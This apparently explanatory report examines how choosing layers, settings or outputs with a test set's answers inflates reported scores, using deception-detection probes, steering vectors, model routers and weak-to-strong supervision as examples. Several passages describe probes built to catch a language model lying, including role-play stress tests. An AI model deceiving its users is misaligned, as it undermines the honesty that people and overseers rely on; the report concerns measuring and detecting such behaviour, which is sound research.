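# Evaluations that use the test answers: oracle selection and its effect on comparisons of AI safety methods

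## What it means for an evaluation to use the answers

Oracle selection means using a test set's correct answers to choose an output, a setting or a model, then reporting the score on that same test set. The term comes from computer science, where an oracle is a source of answers that a procedure can consult but could not produce itself. In AI safety research, oracle selection occurs in evaluations of lie detectors, techniques for steering a model's behaviour, and training methods for tasks that people cannot easily check. Someone using such a method in practice has no answer key, so they may get worse results than the reported score suggests.

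Suppose a team wants to detect deception by a language model. The model processes text through 32 layers in sequence, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The team trains a separate small classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations, then runs all 32 probes on a test set of conversations that people have already labeled honest or deceptive. The probe at layer 17 scores highest, with 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the team reports 0.93 as the performance of its method.

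The 0.93 is the highest score among 32 candidate layers, selected using the test answers. A company that installs the probe can't deliberately select the best layer for its own conversations this way, because it must choose one before the first conversation arrives and its conversations are unlabeled. It might choose layer 17 by luck, or sensibly copy it from the team's paper, but it couldn't count on getting the same score. The highest of 32 noisy scores tends to overstate the quality of the probe behind it, an effect known as the winner's curse, and another layer may do best on the company's conversations.

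Published work includes similar cases. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares its own method with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of training a probe without labels, and reports CCS's highest accuracy across layers. It also takes the better of two readings of each probe. CCS sorts statements into two groups without identifying which is true, so a probe that is right 33% of the time in one reading is right 67% of the time in the other, and choosing the better reading requires the answers. Both choices favored CCS, which still scored lower than the paper's own method. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, also trained deception probes across a model with 32 layers, but they chose layer 12 using only the training data.

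### The data, the probe and the score

Researchers split their labelled examples, whose correct answers they know, into three sets. They fit a method on the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and measure the chosen version on the test data. When labelled examples are scarce, they can use cross-validation instead of a separate validation set. They split the training data into five parts, fit the method on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for scoring. Bajwa and Poesio did this at every layer and chose the earliest layer with the highest average score.

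Using test labels to compute a score is legitimate, just as an examiner needs the answer key to mark a final exam. In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, an audit of programs that look for unusual molecules and networks, Lu and Yan (2026) treat the use of test labels as a problem only when the labels also guide the choice of model. The team with the 32 probes is like a school that enters 32 pupils for the final and advertises the highest mark as what a pupil can expect.

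A probe measures a model's activations instead of relying on what the model says. The simplest kind uses the difference between two averages. Bajwa and Poesio gave their model the same true facts twice, once after an instruction describing an honest assistant and once after an instruction describing a deceptive one. They averaged the activations in each condition and subtracted the honest average μ⁻ from the deceptive average μ⁺, which gives a direction in the space of activations, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. A new conversation with activations x gets the score θ·x, which grows the further x lies along that direction.

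The usual measure for such a detector is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If an airport scanner gives every suitcase a suspicion score, its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen suitcase with contraband scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, with a tie counting as half. Two suitcases with contraband and three without make six such pairs, and a scanner that orders five of them correctly has an AUROC of 5/6, about 0.83. A value below 0.5 means that the scanner tends to score clean suitcases higher. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so someone has to decide separately which score should set off the alarm.

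The same kind of direction can also change a model's behaviour. Researchers add it to the activations at some layer while the model is writing, and call it a steering vector. Bajwa and Poesio scaled their vectors so that a strength of 1 moves the average honest activation onto the average deceptive one. They tried seven strengths from −2 to 2, and the text often lost coherence at the extremes. Researchers must therefore also choose a layer and a strength before they can use the method.

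In best-of-n, the model produces n outputs for the same request and a scorer picks the one to keep. The scorer can be a second model that rates outputs, which can also be used in deployment, or the answer key, which is available only in testing.

### Where the answers get in

Researchers can use test labels to make a choice for each item, for each dataset or for the method as a whole, and the level determines how many decisions depend on the labels. On a test set of a thousand questions, a researcher who uses the labels to pick the best of several outputs for each question makes a thousand decisions with them, while one who uses them to pick a layer makes one.

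Per-item selection can therefore change a score greatly. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, studied an image classifier that examines 64 randomly cropped copies of each picture and must decide which copies to trust. They looked at pictures that the classifier got wrong after averaging its predictions, although at least one copy had led to the right answer. Trusting random copies gave 17.17% accuracy on these pictures, and trusting the copies on which the classifier was most certain gave 20.15%. Picking copies with the help of the true label gave 84.03%. Researchers in algorithm selection, where a program must choose a solver for each problem, call this kind of per-item oracle the "virtual best solver", a hypothetical program that always runs whichever real solver does best on the problem at hand.

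The opening case selects at the dataset level, choosing one of 32 layers for the whole test set. Evaluations often repeat that choice for every dataset they cover. Even a single choice can affect the reported result. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, found that choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

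At the level of the method, the choices concern hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust), the point at which training stops, and the threshold for an alarm. These choices are few and easy to overlook because they often happen inside the code. Lu and Yan's audit centres on UB-GOLD, a benchmark whose paper discloses tuning hyperparameters on test AUROC. The released training loop also kept the checkpoint (the saved state of the model) with the highest test AUROC, a step the paper does not describe. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran clean and leaky versions of the same workflow on about two thousand tabular datasets. Choosing the configuration, the random seed or the stopping point on test data raised AUROC by 0.008 to 0.045 on average.

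### Four ways to choose a layer

The team in the opening case used oracle selection. It could have chosen its layer in other ways, which differ in the labels they require.

Held-out selection uses labelled data from the same distribution as the test set, but never the test items themselves. The team would split its labelled conversations in two, find the best layer on one half, and report that layer's performance on the other half. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* when they looked for a single deception probe to use everywhere. They set aside 25 honest and 25 deceptive samples from each of three evaluation datasets, used those samples to choose the probe, and excluded them from the final scoring.

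Transferred selection uses labelled data from a different distribution. For example, the team might pick its layer on staged role-play and then test the probe on transcripts from real use. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared probes on a new dataset of models playing characters such as flat-earthers and medieval physicians. They normally chose each probe's layer on validation data held out from that probe's training set. For two probes this rule selected layers 4 and 5, which are suspiciously early in the network, so they chose again on an older labelled role-play dataset and got layers 22 and 36. They say the switch gave those probes an advantage, and they also report the results for the early layers.

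The kind of selection a study has used depends on the test set as much as on the procedure. Bajwa and Poesio's choice of layer 12 is held-out selection when they test on the 20% of their facts that they had kept back, but transferred selection when they test on scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) picked layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation on synthetic conversations, so its choice is transferred selection for any test on real conversations.

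Label-free selection uses no correct answers. The team could fix the last layer in advance, take a vote among the 32 probes, or look for a property of the activations that tends to go with good probes. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) takes the third approach, using an index based on the geometry of unlabelled data, and recovers 40% of the performance gap between the last layer and the best one. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) bases its criteria on guesses about why middle layers often work well, for example that they compress redundant information and keep the structure needed for the task.

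The score from held-out selection is roughly what a user with the same labels could expect, but a user may not have those labels. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, examined the claim that language models learn a task from a handful of examples. Earlier studies had used many more labelled examples to tune the wording of the prompt. Perez and colleagues instead chose prompts using two criteria that need only the handful. Both criteria did only marginally better than choosing at random and much worse than selection with the extra examples, so a good deal of the earlier performance had depended on the extra labels.

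Labels are harder to get for deception. A firm's staff could mark a few hundred transcripts for rudeness, but a successful lie looks honest to the person marking it, and a deception detector is most useful where nobody can label the transcripts. A held-out score is best read as the performance a method reaches when a certain number of labels is available, which was 150 for Natarajan and colleagues.

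Fields use different names for these kinds of selection, which can mislead readers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied image classifiers that must work in a setting absent from their training, such as sketches after training on photographs. They use "oracle" for selection on a separate validation set from the new setting, which is held-out selection in this report's terms. They do not accept it as a valid benchmark, because a method for unseen settings should not have access to labels from them. They recommend that each method come with its own selection rule, and they consider a method without one incomplete.

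### When an oracle is legitimate

Sukumar and Thayasiyam write that "an oracle is not a method" and report their oracle result of 84.03% as an upper bound on what any rule for choosing among the same copies could achieve. The figure is right for that purpose. Better selection is not worth pursuing if an oracle barely beats a random choice, but a wide margin means that the right answers are already among the candidates and the difficulty is in recognising them.

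Some findings require using the test answers. In *Hyperparameter Tuning and Model Evaluation in Causal Effect Estimation*, Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023) studied how to estimate a treatment's effect on an individual. The true effect can't be observed in practice, because nobody both receives and does not receive the treatment, but benchmark data can include both outcomes. They used this ground truth to pick the best settings for each estimator, while acknowledging that practitioners could not, and found that most estimators then perform about equally well. The usual selection criteria fell well short of this ideal, so they concluded that the selection of settings limits performance more than the choice of estimator does.

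The ceiling set by an oracle may be far above anything a real selector can reach. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) states that "oracle headroom is not achieved utility." *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether looking up financial formulas helps language models answer exam questions. An oracle that used the correct answers, labelled nondeployable in the paper, gained 7.25 and 7.46 points in two set-ups. A gate that had to decide in advance when the lookup was worthwhile gained 0.39 points on held-out questions. The information needed to tell a good candidate from a bad one may be missing from everything available to a real selector.

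An oracle can be hard to notice when it replaces only one step of a system. *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores* (Zhang, Tang and Zhu, 2026) examines programs that first pick a family of algorithms and then one algorithm within it. A common way of scoring them uses the program's real choice of family but then assumes it picks the best algorithm in that family, which gives a score that no working program has. On five benchmarks, replacing this assumed choice with a learned one lowered the score by between 0.012 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues ask for both scores to be reported side by side.

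Besides the probe chosen on held-out samples, Natarajan and colleagues report the best probe in hindsight for each dataset, and they call that figure a performance ceiling. They also argue that a user who knows in advance which type of deception to expect could reach it. The ceiling alone doesn't establish this claim, which they support with separate experiments on synthetic data. In those experiments, probes matched to the type of deception often beat the standard probe.

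Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add two conditions for using an oracle. Researchers should label the result as an oracle result and not compare it with baselines tuned without an oracle. They should also limit access to the answers, since with unlimited access they could train on the test data. Lu and Yan likewise want oracle scores marked as diagnostic upper bounds. UB-GOLD's paper described its results as upper bounds. Later papers reused its baseline figures, and readers could mistake an upper bound for an ordinary result if a paper copies the figure without the label.

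## How picking the best test score inflates it

The team with the 32 probes would overstate its method's performance even if the probes worked equally well at all 32 layers. Any finite test set contains some conversations that happen to suit one probe better than another, so equally good probes get different scores, and the highest score is probably partly due to luck.

The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When several companies bid for an oil lease that is worth the same to each, the company that overestimates its value most tends to win, and then pays too much. Arbuzov (2026) writes in *Decision System Engineering* that when the options are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest error.

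### The expected overstatement

Let μ be the true AUROC of every layer, meaning the score its probe would get on an unlimited supply of similar conversations. On one test set, a probe scores μ + s·Z. Here s is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, and Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the errors are independent, the highest of k scores is μ plus s times the largest of k such draws. On average it exceeds the truth by

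s · m(k),

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normals.

There is a simple upper limit on m(k). Take any positive number t. The exponential of t times the largest draw is one of the k terms exp(t·Z), so it can't exceed their sum, and each term averages exp(t²/2). The average of exp(t·max) is therefore at most k·exp(t²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, so exp(t·m(k)) obeys the same limit. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives m(k) ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), which gives

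m(k) ≤ √(2 ln k).

This limit grows very slowly with k and is loose when there are few options. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that it gives 1.67 for four options, while the true value is about 1.03.

Suppose that all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.70 and that s is 0.03, which is roughly the standard error for a test set of 150 deceptive and 150 honest conversations. For k = 32, m(k) is about 2.07, so the expected best score is 0.70 + 0.03 × 2.07, or about 0.76. The upper limit is 0.78. The team would report a gain of six points over a typical layer even though no layer is better than any other.

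| Options tried | m(k) | Expected best AUROC | With errors correlated at 0.9 | With four times the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.717 | 0.705 | 0.708 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.731 | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.753 | 0.717 | 0.726 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.762 | 0.720 | 0.731 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.775 | 0.724 | 0.738 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.797 | 0.731 | 0.749 |

The true AUROC is 0.70 in every row. Each of the last two columns changes one thing about the example, and the last column keeps the errors independent. Going from one option to 32 inflates the best score by 0.062, while going from 32 to 1,000 adds only another 0.035. The count k includes every combination the team tried, so ten training settings at each of 32 layers make 320 options.

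### Shared errors and larger test sets

Independent errors are a pessimistic assumption for layers. All 32 probes read the same conversations through the same model, and a conversation that misleads the probe at layer 16 will probably mislead the one at layer 17 too. If any two probes' errors have a correlation of ρ, each error splits into a part that all probes share, with standard deviation s√ρ, and a part of the probe's own, with standard deviation s√(1−ρ). The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together. It has no influence on which probe wins, and it averages to zero over test sets. Only the separate parts inflate the maximum, so the expected overstatement becomes

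s · √(1−ρ) · m(k).

With ρ = 0.9, the square root is 0.32, and the expected best score in the example falls from 0.76 to 0.72. Noise therefore inflates the best score less than the simple formula predicts when a team picks among neighbouring layers. This reduction is smaller when the team picks among unrelated methods.

More test data also reduces the overstatement, but halving it takes about four times as many test items, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on 14 public leaderboards, where the options are competing language models. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models again, and recorded how far each new winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After scaling the result to the benchmark's real size, they estimated that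 the leaders' scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The largest figure came from a benchmark with 50 tasks and the smallest from one with 988. They also ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and subtracting the estimated overstatement reduced this error to 0.73.

SWE-bench Verified, one of the leaderboards Xu and colleagues analyze, ranks 173 models on 500 programming tasks, and the two joint leaders solve 79.2%. A score like that has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so if 173 equally good models made independent errors, the winner's score would be inflated by nearly five points. Xu and colleagues estimate that it is inflated by 0.9 points. The inflation is smaller because most of the models are too weak to win by luck, and those near the top tend to fail on the same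 tasks.

Very small test sets can produce much larger errors. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions, keeping each rewrite that scores better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate questions, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher. These loops reuse the same questions over many rounds, so the formula for a single choice applies only to the first round. In later rounds, the average overstatement relative to the starting instruction's was 13.6 points with 16 questions and 1.7 with 256. This is an eightfold drop, but the square-root rule predicts a fourfold one for 16 times as much data.

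### The older work on model selection

Statisticians knew about this problem long before language models. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) traces the discussion back to Stone in 1974. Machine learning took up the version of the argument in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010), which *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) calls foundational.

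Cawley and Talbot showed that a validation score can be unreliable for choosing settings even if it is unbiased, that is, correct on average for any one setting. Researchers often valued scores for this property. But a search for the best score favors settings that happen to suit one particular sample, and this effect grows as the score varies more between samples. Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier on 1,000 simulated datasets of 64 examples each and tracked the average cross-validation error, which guided the tuning, and the average true error. The cross-validation error fell throughout, while the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose.

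Noisy selection can lead to a worse choice as well as an inflated score. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier, one with a single adjustable scale for all its inputs and one with a separate scale for each. The flexible version can copy the simple one exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On the "heart" dataset, which has 13 inputs and 170 training examples, the flexible version scored better on the tuning criterion but made errors on 22.8% of test cases, against 16.7% for the simple version. The flexible version had more settings to tune, which gave it more ways to fit the noise.

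They also measured how selection affects a published score. Some researchers chose their settings once, using all the available data, and then ran cross-validation with those settings fixed. Their search for settings had therefore already used the test part of every fold. On all 13 benchmark datasets, this procedure gave a lower error than repeating the selection inside each fold. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points with only two settings to tune, and was often as large as the difference between competing algorithms. Nested cross-validation avoids this problem by treating selection as part of the method, so that the data used for scoring never influence it.

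The bias is sometimes too small to be worth correcting. McLatchie and Vehtari find that it is negligible when one candidate is much better than the rest, because luck then rarely decides the winner. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) shows mathematically that the bias builds up while the candidates are close and becomes negligible once one is clearly ahead.

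### Noise and real differences

Layers differ in quality, so part of the gap between the best layer and a typical one can be real. Suppose the true AUROCs of the 32 layers average 0.70 and have a standard deviation d of 0.04, with s still 0.03 and the errors independent. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05, and the expected best score is 0.70 + 0.05 × 2.07, or 0.803.

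On average, the real share of that lead is d²/(d² + s²), which is 64% here. The chosen layer has an expected true AUROC of 0.766, and the other 0.037 is noise. Arbuzov and Hu and Tang both give the general result, which in this notation makes the expected overstatement

m(k) · s² / √(d² + s²).

When d is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. As the real differences grow, it shrinks towards zero.

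If the team tests its chosen layer on fresh conversations from the same source, it should expect a score of about 0.766. The noise that favoured the layer on the old test set will not carry over. The remaining lead of 0.066 over an average layer is real and will persist in new tests.

A user may still not get that lead. Someone who has no labels and picks a layer at random can expect a score of 0.70. Copying the team's layer works if the same layers are good on the user's own conversations. A fresh test on the team's kind of conversation measures how good the chosen layer is there, but it doesn't show whether that layer suits the user's conversations or how someone without the labels would have found it.

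The problem is worse when the oracle chooses again for every item, for example by sending each question to whichever of five models answers it best. Collecting fresh answers to the same questions will show whether those choices were lucky, but a user still won't know which model to try on a question nobody has labelled. A per-item oracle gap can therefore persist through any amount of retesting while users still have no way to match the oracle's score.

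### Measuring the noise by shuffling

In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) tested how much of one such gap was noise. They trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model five times on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed. They then collected 16 responses from each of the five resulting versions to each of 240 test problems.

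Cakiroglu and colleagues compared the best single version with an oracle that used, for each problem, the version with the highest success rate. A problem counted as covered if at least 10% of the version's responses were correct, meaning two or more out of 16. The oracle covered about 27 more of the 240 problems, a difference of 11.3 percentage points. This could suggest that the seeds had produced versions that specialize in different problems, and that it would be worth building a program to assign problems to versions.

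Their re-deal test estimates how large a gap would appear with no specialists at all:

1. Take one problem and pool the 80 recorded outcomes, each marked right or wrong, from all five versions.
2. Shuffle the outcomes and deal them into five groups of 16. The problem keeps its total number of correct answers, and so its difficulty, but no group belongs to a particular version any more.
3. Do the same for every problem, then compute the oracle gap from the shuffled groups exactly as from the real data.
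4. Repeat the whole procedure 2,000 times, and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

One of their problems had 80 responses, 16 from each of five versions, and ten were correct. The most successful version gave four of the correct answers, a success rate of 25% against 12.5% overall. Chance alone could produce a gap this large. If ten correct answers are divided at random among five groups of 16 responses, some group gets four or more about half the time.

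Over all 240 problems, the shuffled data had an average gap of 0.096, so chance alone reproduced most of the real gap of 0.113. In 7.4% of the shuffles, the gap was at least as large as the real one, so the result was not significant at the usual 5% level. A second test also preserved each version's total number of correct answers, in case one version was simply better overall, and gave nearly the same average gap, 0.095. When the team required a success rate of 20% or 30% instead of 10%, the real gap was slightly smaller than the shuffled one.

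The gap also grew with the number of versions, as the winner's curse predicts. Going from two versions to five raised it by 0.058 in the real data and by 0.051 in the shuffled data.

Cakiroglu and colleagues checked the result in two other ways. First, they split each version's 16 responses in half, used eight to choose both a version for each problem and the best single version overall, and scored those choices on the other eight. The gap fell to 0.020. They also collected 64 new responses from each version to each problem, which made every success rate more precise. The apparent gap was 0.058, and shuffling reproduced 0.047 of it.

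### What the test can miss

Failing to find specialists is weak evidence that none exist if the test would often miss them. Cakiroglu and colleagues simulated versions that differed slightly on every problem. The test detected a real gap of about 0.05 in half of the simulated datasets, but almost never detected a gap of about 0.02. With 64 responses, detection of the 0.05 gap rose to 90%, but the test still found the 0.02 gap only 15% of the time.

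Subtracting the shuffled gap from the observed gap underestimates the real gap. In simulations with real gaps of 0.02 or more, this subtraction recovered only 14% to 35% of the real gap at 16 responses. In the layer example, the best score led the average by 0.103, and noise alone would have produced a lead of 0.062. Subtracting gives 0.041, but the truly best layer leads the average by 0.083. Noise and real differences add as squares, so simple subtraction also removes some of the real difference.

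One of the simulated pools, with a real gap of 0.070, produced an apparent gap of 0.113 and an excess over shuffling of 0.013. The five trained versions produced similar figures, 0.113 and 0.017, so the shuffling test at 16 responses can't rule out a real gap of 0.070. The run with 64 responses is stronger evidence that the gap is small, because its apparent gap was below 0.070, and choosing on half of the responses and scoring on the other half left only 0.003. Most of the original 0.113 was probably noise, although an advantage of a few hundredths could remain.

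Cakiroglu and colleagues also tried the test where they knew, or had good reason to expect, that specialists existed. In one control, they made each version a specialist in one kind of problem by transferring to it up to two correct answers per problem from the other versions. The test detected the specialists, and a simple program that assigned each new problem according to similar earlier ones gained 0.079 of the 0.146 oracle gap. In another, they pooled the five versions with five versions of a smaller model. The test that allows for overall quality found a gap larger than expected by chance, but none of the assignment programs they tried gained anything from it.

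They also created specialists by training two versions for longer, one on geometry problems and the other on a broader set of visual mathematics problems. Each became the better one on its own kind of problem. The oracle gap was 0.054, well above the 0.032 from shuffling, and none of the 2,000 shuffles produced a gap that large. Yet sending each problem to the version trained on its dataset gained nothing at the 10% threshold, because the geometry version reached that threshold more often on both kinds of problem. At a 70% threshold, the same rule gained 0.019, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.040. So specialists may be useful only under some definitions of success, even when the test detects them easily.

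### Real gaps that users cannot collect

In other studies, much more of the gap is real. *VidRouteBench* (2026) covers programs that pick a video-generation setting for each prompt. When the best setting was chosen on one random seed and scored on another, 47% of the gap measured on a single seed persisted. Some of the remaining gap was predictable from the prompt, and a trained selector beat the best fixed choice.

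*The Routing Plateau* (2026) examines programs that assign each question to one of nine language models. An oracle reached 82.7% accuracy, and the best real program reached 68.4%. To test whether lucky answers explained the difference, the study collected ten responses from each model to each of 5,000 questions and counted a model as correct on a question only if most of its responses were correct. The oracle's accuracy barely changed, so lucky answers explain little of the 14.3-point gap, which none of the real programs closed.

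*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) separates the oracle's gain from the most that any selector could gain using only what is known before the models answer. A real selector has only the question, which may not reveal which model will succeed. With eight models and four benchmarks, the oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, and the gap remained above zero on every benchmark after a strict allowance for sampling error. The best usable selector recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of that gap. The main tests were deterministic, so a model that guessed a multiple-choice answer correctly would do so on every run. Rerunning the same questions would therefore reproduce the whole gap, including the part due to lucky guesses, which no selector could learn to predict.

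Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*, looked for the cause of such a failure. They used five models to predict which students would drop out of online courses. Choosing the best model for each student with hindsight beat the strongest single model by 9.7 points on average, but none of their trained selectors beat that model. In their main test, students with similar records shared the same best model only 39% of the time, so the records gave a selector little to learn from. Ten times as much training data did not help. Crosse and colleagues recommend giving the selector different information about the students instead of tuning it further.

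## How an oracle changes a comparison between methods

Papers usually compare a method's score with a rival method's score, and often with a ceiling that indicates how well any method could do. An oracle can raise any of these three figures, and the resulting error depends on which one it raises.

Suppose a baseline scores 60, a rival method 66 and a new method 68, the ceiling is 80, and none of these figures is inflated. Someone then uses the test labels to raise one of the four by two points.

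| Figure raised by the oracle | What readers conclude | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| New method, from 68 to 70 | It leads the rival by 4 points | It leads by 2 |
| Rival, from 66 to 68 | The two methods tie | The new method leads by 2 |
| Ceiling, from 80 to 82 | 14 points of improvement remain | 12 remain |
| Ceiling as part of a ratio, from 80 to 82 | The new method closes 36% of the gap between baseline and ceiling | It closes 40% |

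The last two rows show the same raised ceiling, which strengthens a paper's argument that a problem deserves more work but weakens a paper's claim to have solved much of it.

### When the inflation cancels

Let μ_A and μ_B be the true scores of two methods, and b_A and b_B the average amounts by which oracle selection inflates them. The reported difference is then, on average,

(μ_A − μ_B) + (b_A − b_B).

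If both methods gain equally from the oracle, the second bracket is zero and the comparison is fair, although both scores are too high. The worse method can score higher if it gains more from the oracle than the better method does.

For example, method A might be a probe at a layer fixed in advance, with a true AUROC of 0.74, while method B uses whichever of 32 layers scores best on the test set, each with a true AUROC of 0.70. As in the earlier example, each score has a standard error of 0.03 and the errors are independent. On average, method A scores 0.74 and method B scores about 0.76, so method B appears better by 0.02 even though each of its probes is worse by 0.04. Both scores vary between test sets, and method B comes out ahead on about three in four. If method A also used the best of 32 layers, each with a true AUROC of 0.74, it would score about 0.80 on average and keep its lead.

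Seven independent settings would be enough for method B to match method A. But the reversal depends on the scores being noisy and fairly independent. With errors correlated at 0.9, or with four times as much test data, method B's expected best score falls below 0.74 and method A stays ahead on average. Held-out selection removes the problem, because method B then scores 0.70 on average whichever layer is selected.

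### What makes the inflation unequal

Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, argue that oracle selection favours algorithms with more hyperparameters and training tricks, because these allow more tuning on the test data. They conclude that nobody should use it to compare algorithms, and their own rankings change with the selection rule. The published number of settings can also understate the difference in tuning, since a team may have tried many more versions of its own method during development than of the methods it is compared with.

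Some methods also have noisier scores than others on the same test items. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, collected 30 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from three language models. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary chat model, was right on some attempts and wrong on others for 195 of the problems. For two models trained to reason at length before answering, the numbers were 65 and 63. An oracle that keeps any correct answer would therefore select more lucky answers from the chat model than from the other two.

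The third cause is sensitivity to settings. In the previous section's examples, both sets of 32 layers averaged 0.70, but the best layer scored about 0.76 when the layers were equally good and about 0.80 when their quality varied. Oracle selection gives the more sensitive method this higher score whether or not users can identify the best setting.

### Ceilings that are too high

Researchers often compare a router, a program that sends each question to one of several models, with an oracle that counts a question as solved if any model answered it correctly. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, points out that the oracle has an advantage no router could have. A router must commit to a model before seeing its answer. If model m answers question i correctly with probability p_im, the best possible router succeeds with probability

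R_i = max over m of p_im.

An oracle that reads every answer and keeps a correct one succeeds, if the models' answers are independent, with probability

U_i = 1 − the product over m of (1 − p_im).

Suppose ten models each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. No router can do better than 10%, since the models are equally good. The oracle succeeds 65% of the time because it gets ten attempts. With 11 open models, the average difference between the oracle's accuracy and the best possible router's was 0.37 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems, 3.54 on competition mathematics and 5.10 on graduate-level science.

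In the later study, which used three stronger models, there was less room for improvement of either kind. Always using the best single model gave 96.1% accuracy, choosing the best model for each problem gave 97.4%, and keeping any correct answer from the three gave 98.0%. So about a third of the gap between the best single model and the any-correct oracle was out of reach for any router. Asking the smallest model three times and keeping any correct answer also gave about 98.0%, so the oracle's score is weak evidence that the models have different strengths.

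Many benchmarks record only one answer per model, so the oracle's score depends on which answer was recorded. For one pair of models, Chen computed the oracle's score separately from each of the 30 recorded answers and got scores from 95.2% to 98.0%. That 2.8-point range is larger than the 0.58 points that perfect routing between the two models would have gained. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown had already described the same problem for programs that solve logic and planning problems in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*. They argued that running each solver once and recording the best result makes the virtual best solver look better than it is.

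Averaging several answers reduces this bias slowly. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, tested 21 language models on 16 benchmarks, with ten answers per model to each question. Picking the model with the highest observed success rate on each question inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%. They approximate the bias for L equally good models with G answers each as σ·√(2 ln L / G), where σ is the standard deviation of a single answer's score. This formula is the winner's-curse limit from the previous section, applied to each question separately.

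After correcting for the bias, Fowler and colleagues still found a substantial gap between the best single model for each benchmark, which averaged 82.4%, and a perfect choice of model for each question, which would average 88.8%. Their headline result, an 82% reduction in errors, also requires a judge that picks the best of several answers, makes no mistakes and costs nothing, and on a benchmark only the answer key meets those conditions. The 88.8% and the 82% both come from oracles, although Fowler and colleagues call these gains achievable today. The best usable selector that Shihab and colleagues tested recovered at most 14.4% of a comparable gap.

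### Shares of a gap

When researchers report how much of a gap a method closes, the oracle's score enters the denominator. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), a survey, gives the standard measure for programs that choose a solver for each problem:

(selector − single best solver) / (virtual best solver − single best solver).

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced a similar ratio for studying how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, and its accuracy is the weak score. They then trained a large model on the small model's labels, errors included, which gives the weak-to-strong score. Finally, they trained the large model on correct labels to get a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

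PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

A PGR of 0 means that the large model performs no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it performs as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. The ceiling is a legitimate oracle because it uses correct labels openly. The weak-to-strong score should not use them, because the experiment simulates a situation in which nobody has them.

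Suppose the weak score is 60, the ceiling is 80, and the weak-to-strong score, obtained without using the test answers, is 68. The PGR is 8/20, or 40%. If a researcher instead keeps the training checkpoint with the highest test accuracy, and this raises the weak-to-strong score to 70, the PGR becomes 10/20, or 50%, so two points of accuracy add ten points to the PGR. Inflating only the weak score by two points would lower the PGR to 6/18, or 33%. If all three scores rise by two points, the PGR stays at 40%.

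Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development. To limit the effect, they held out their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of their language tasks throughout the project.

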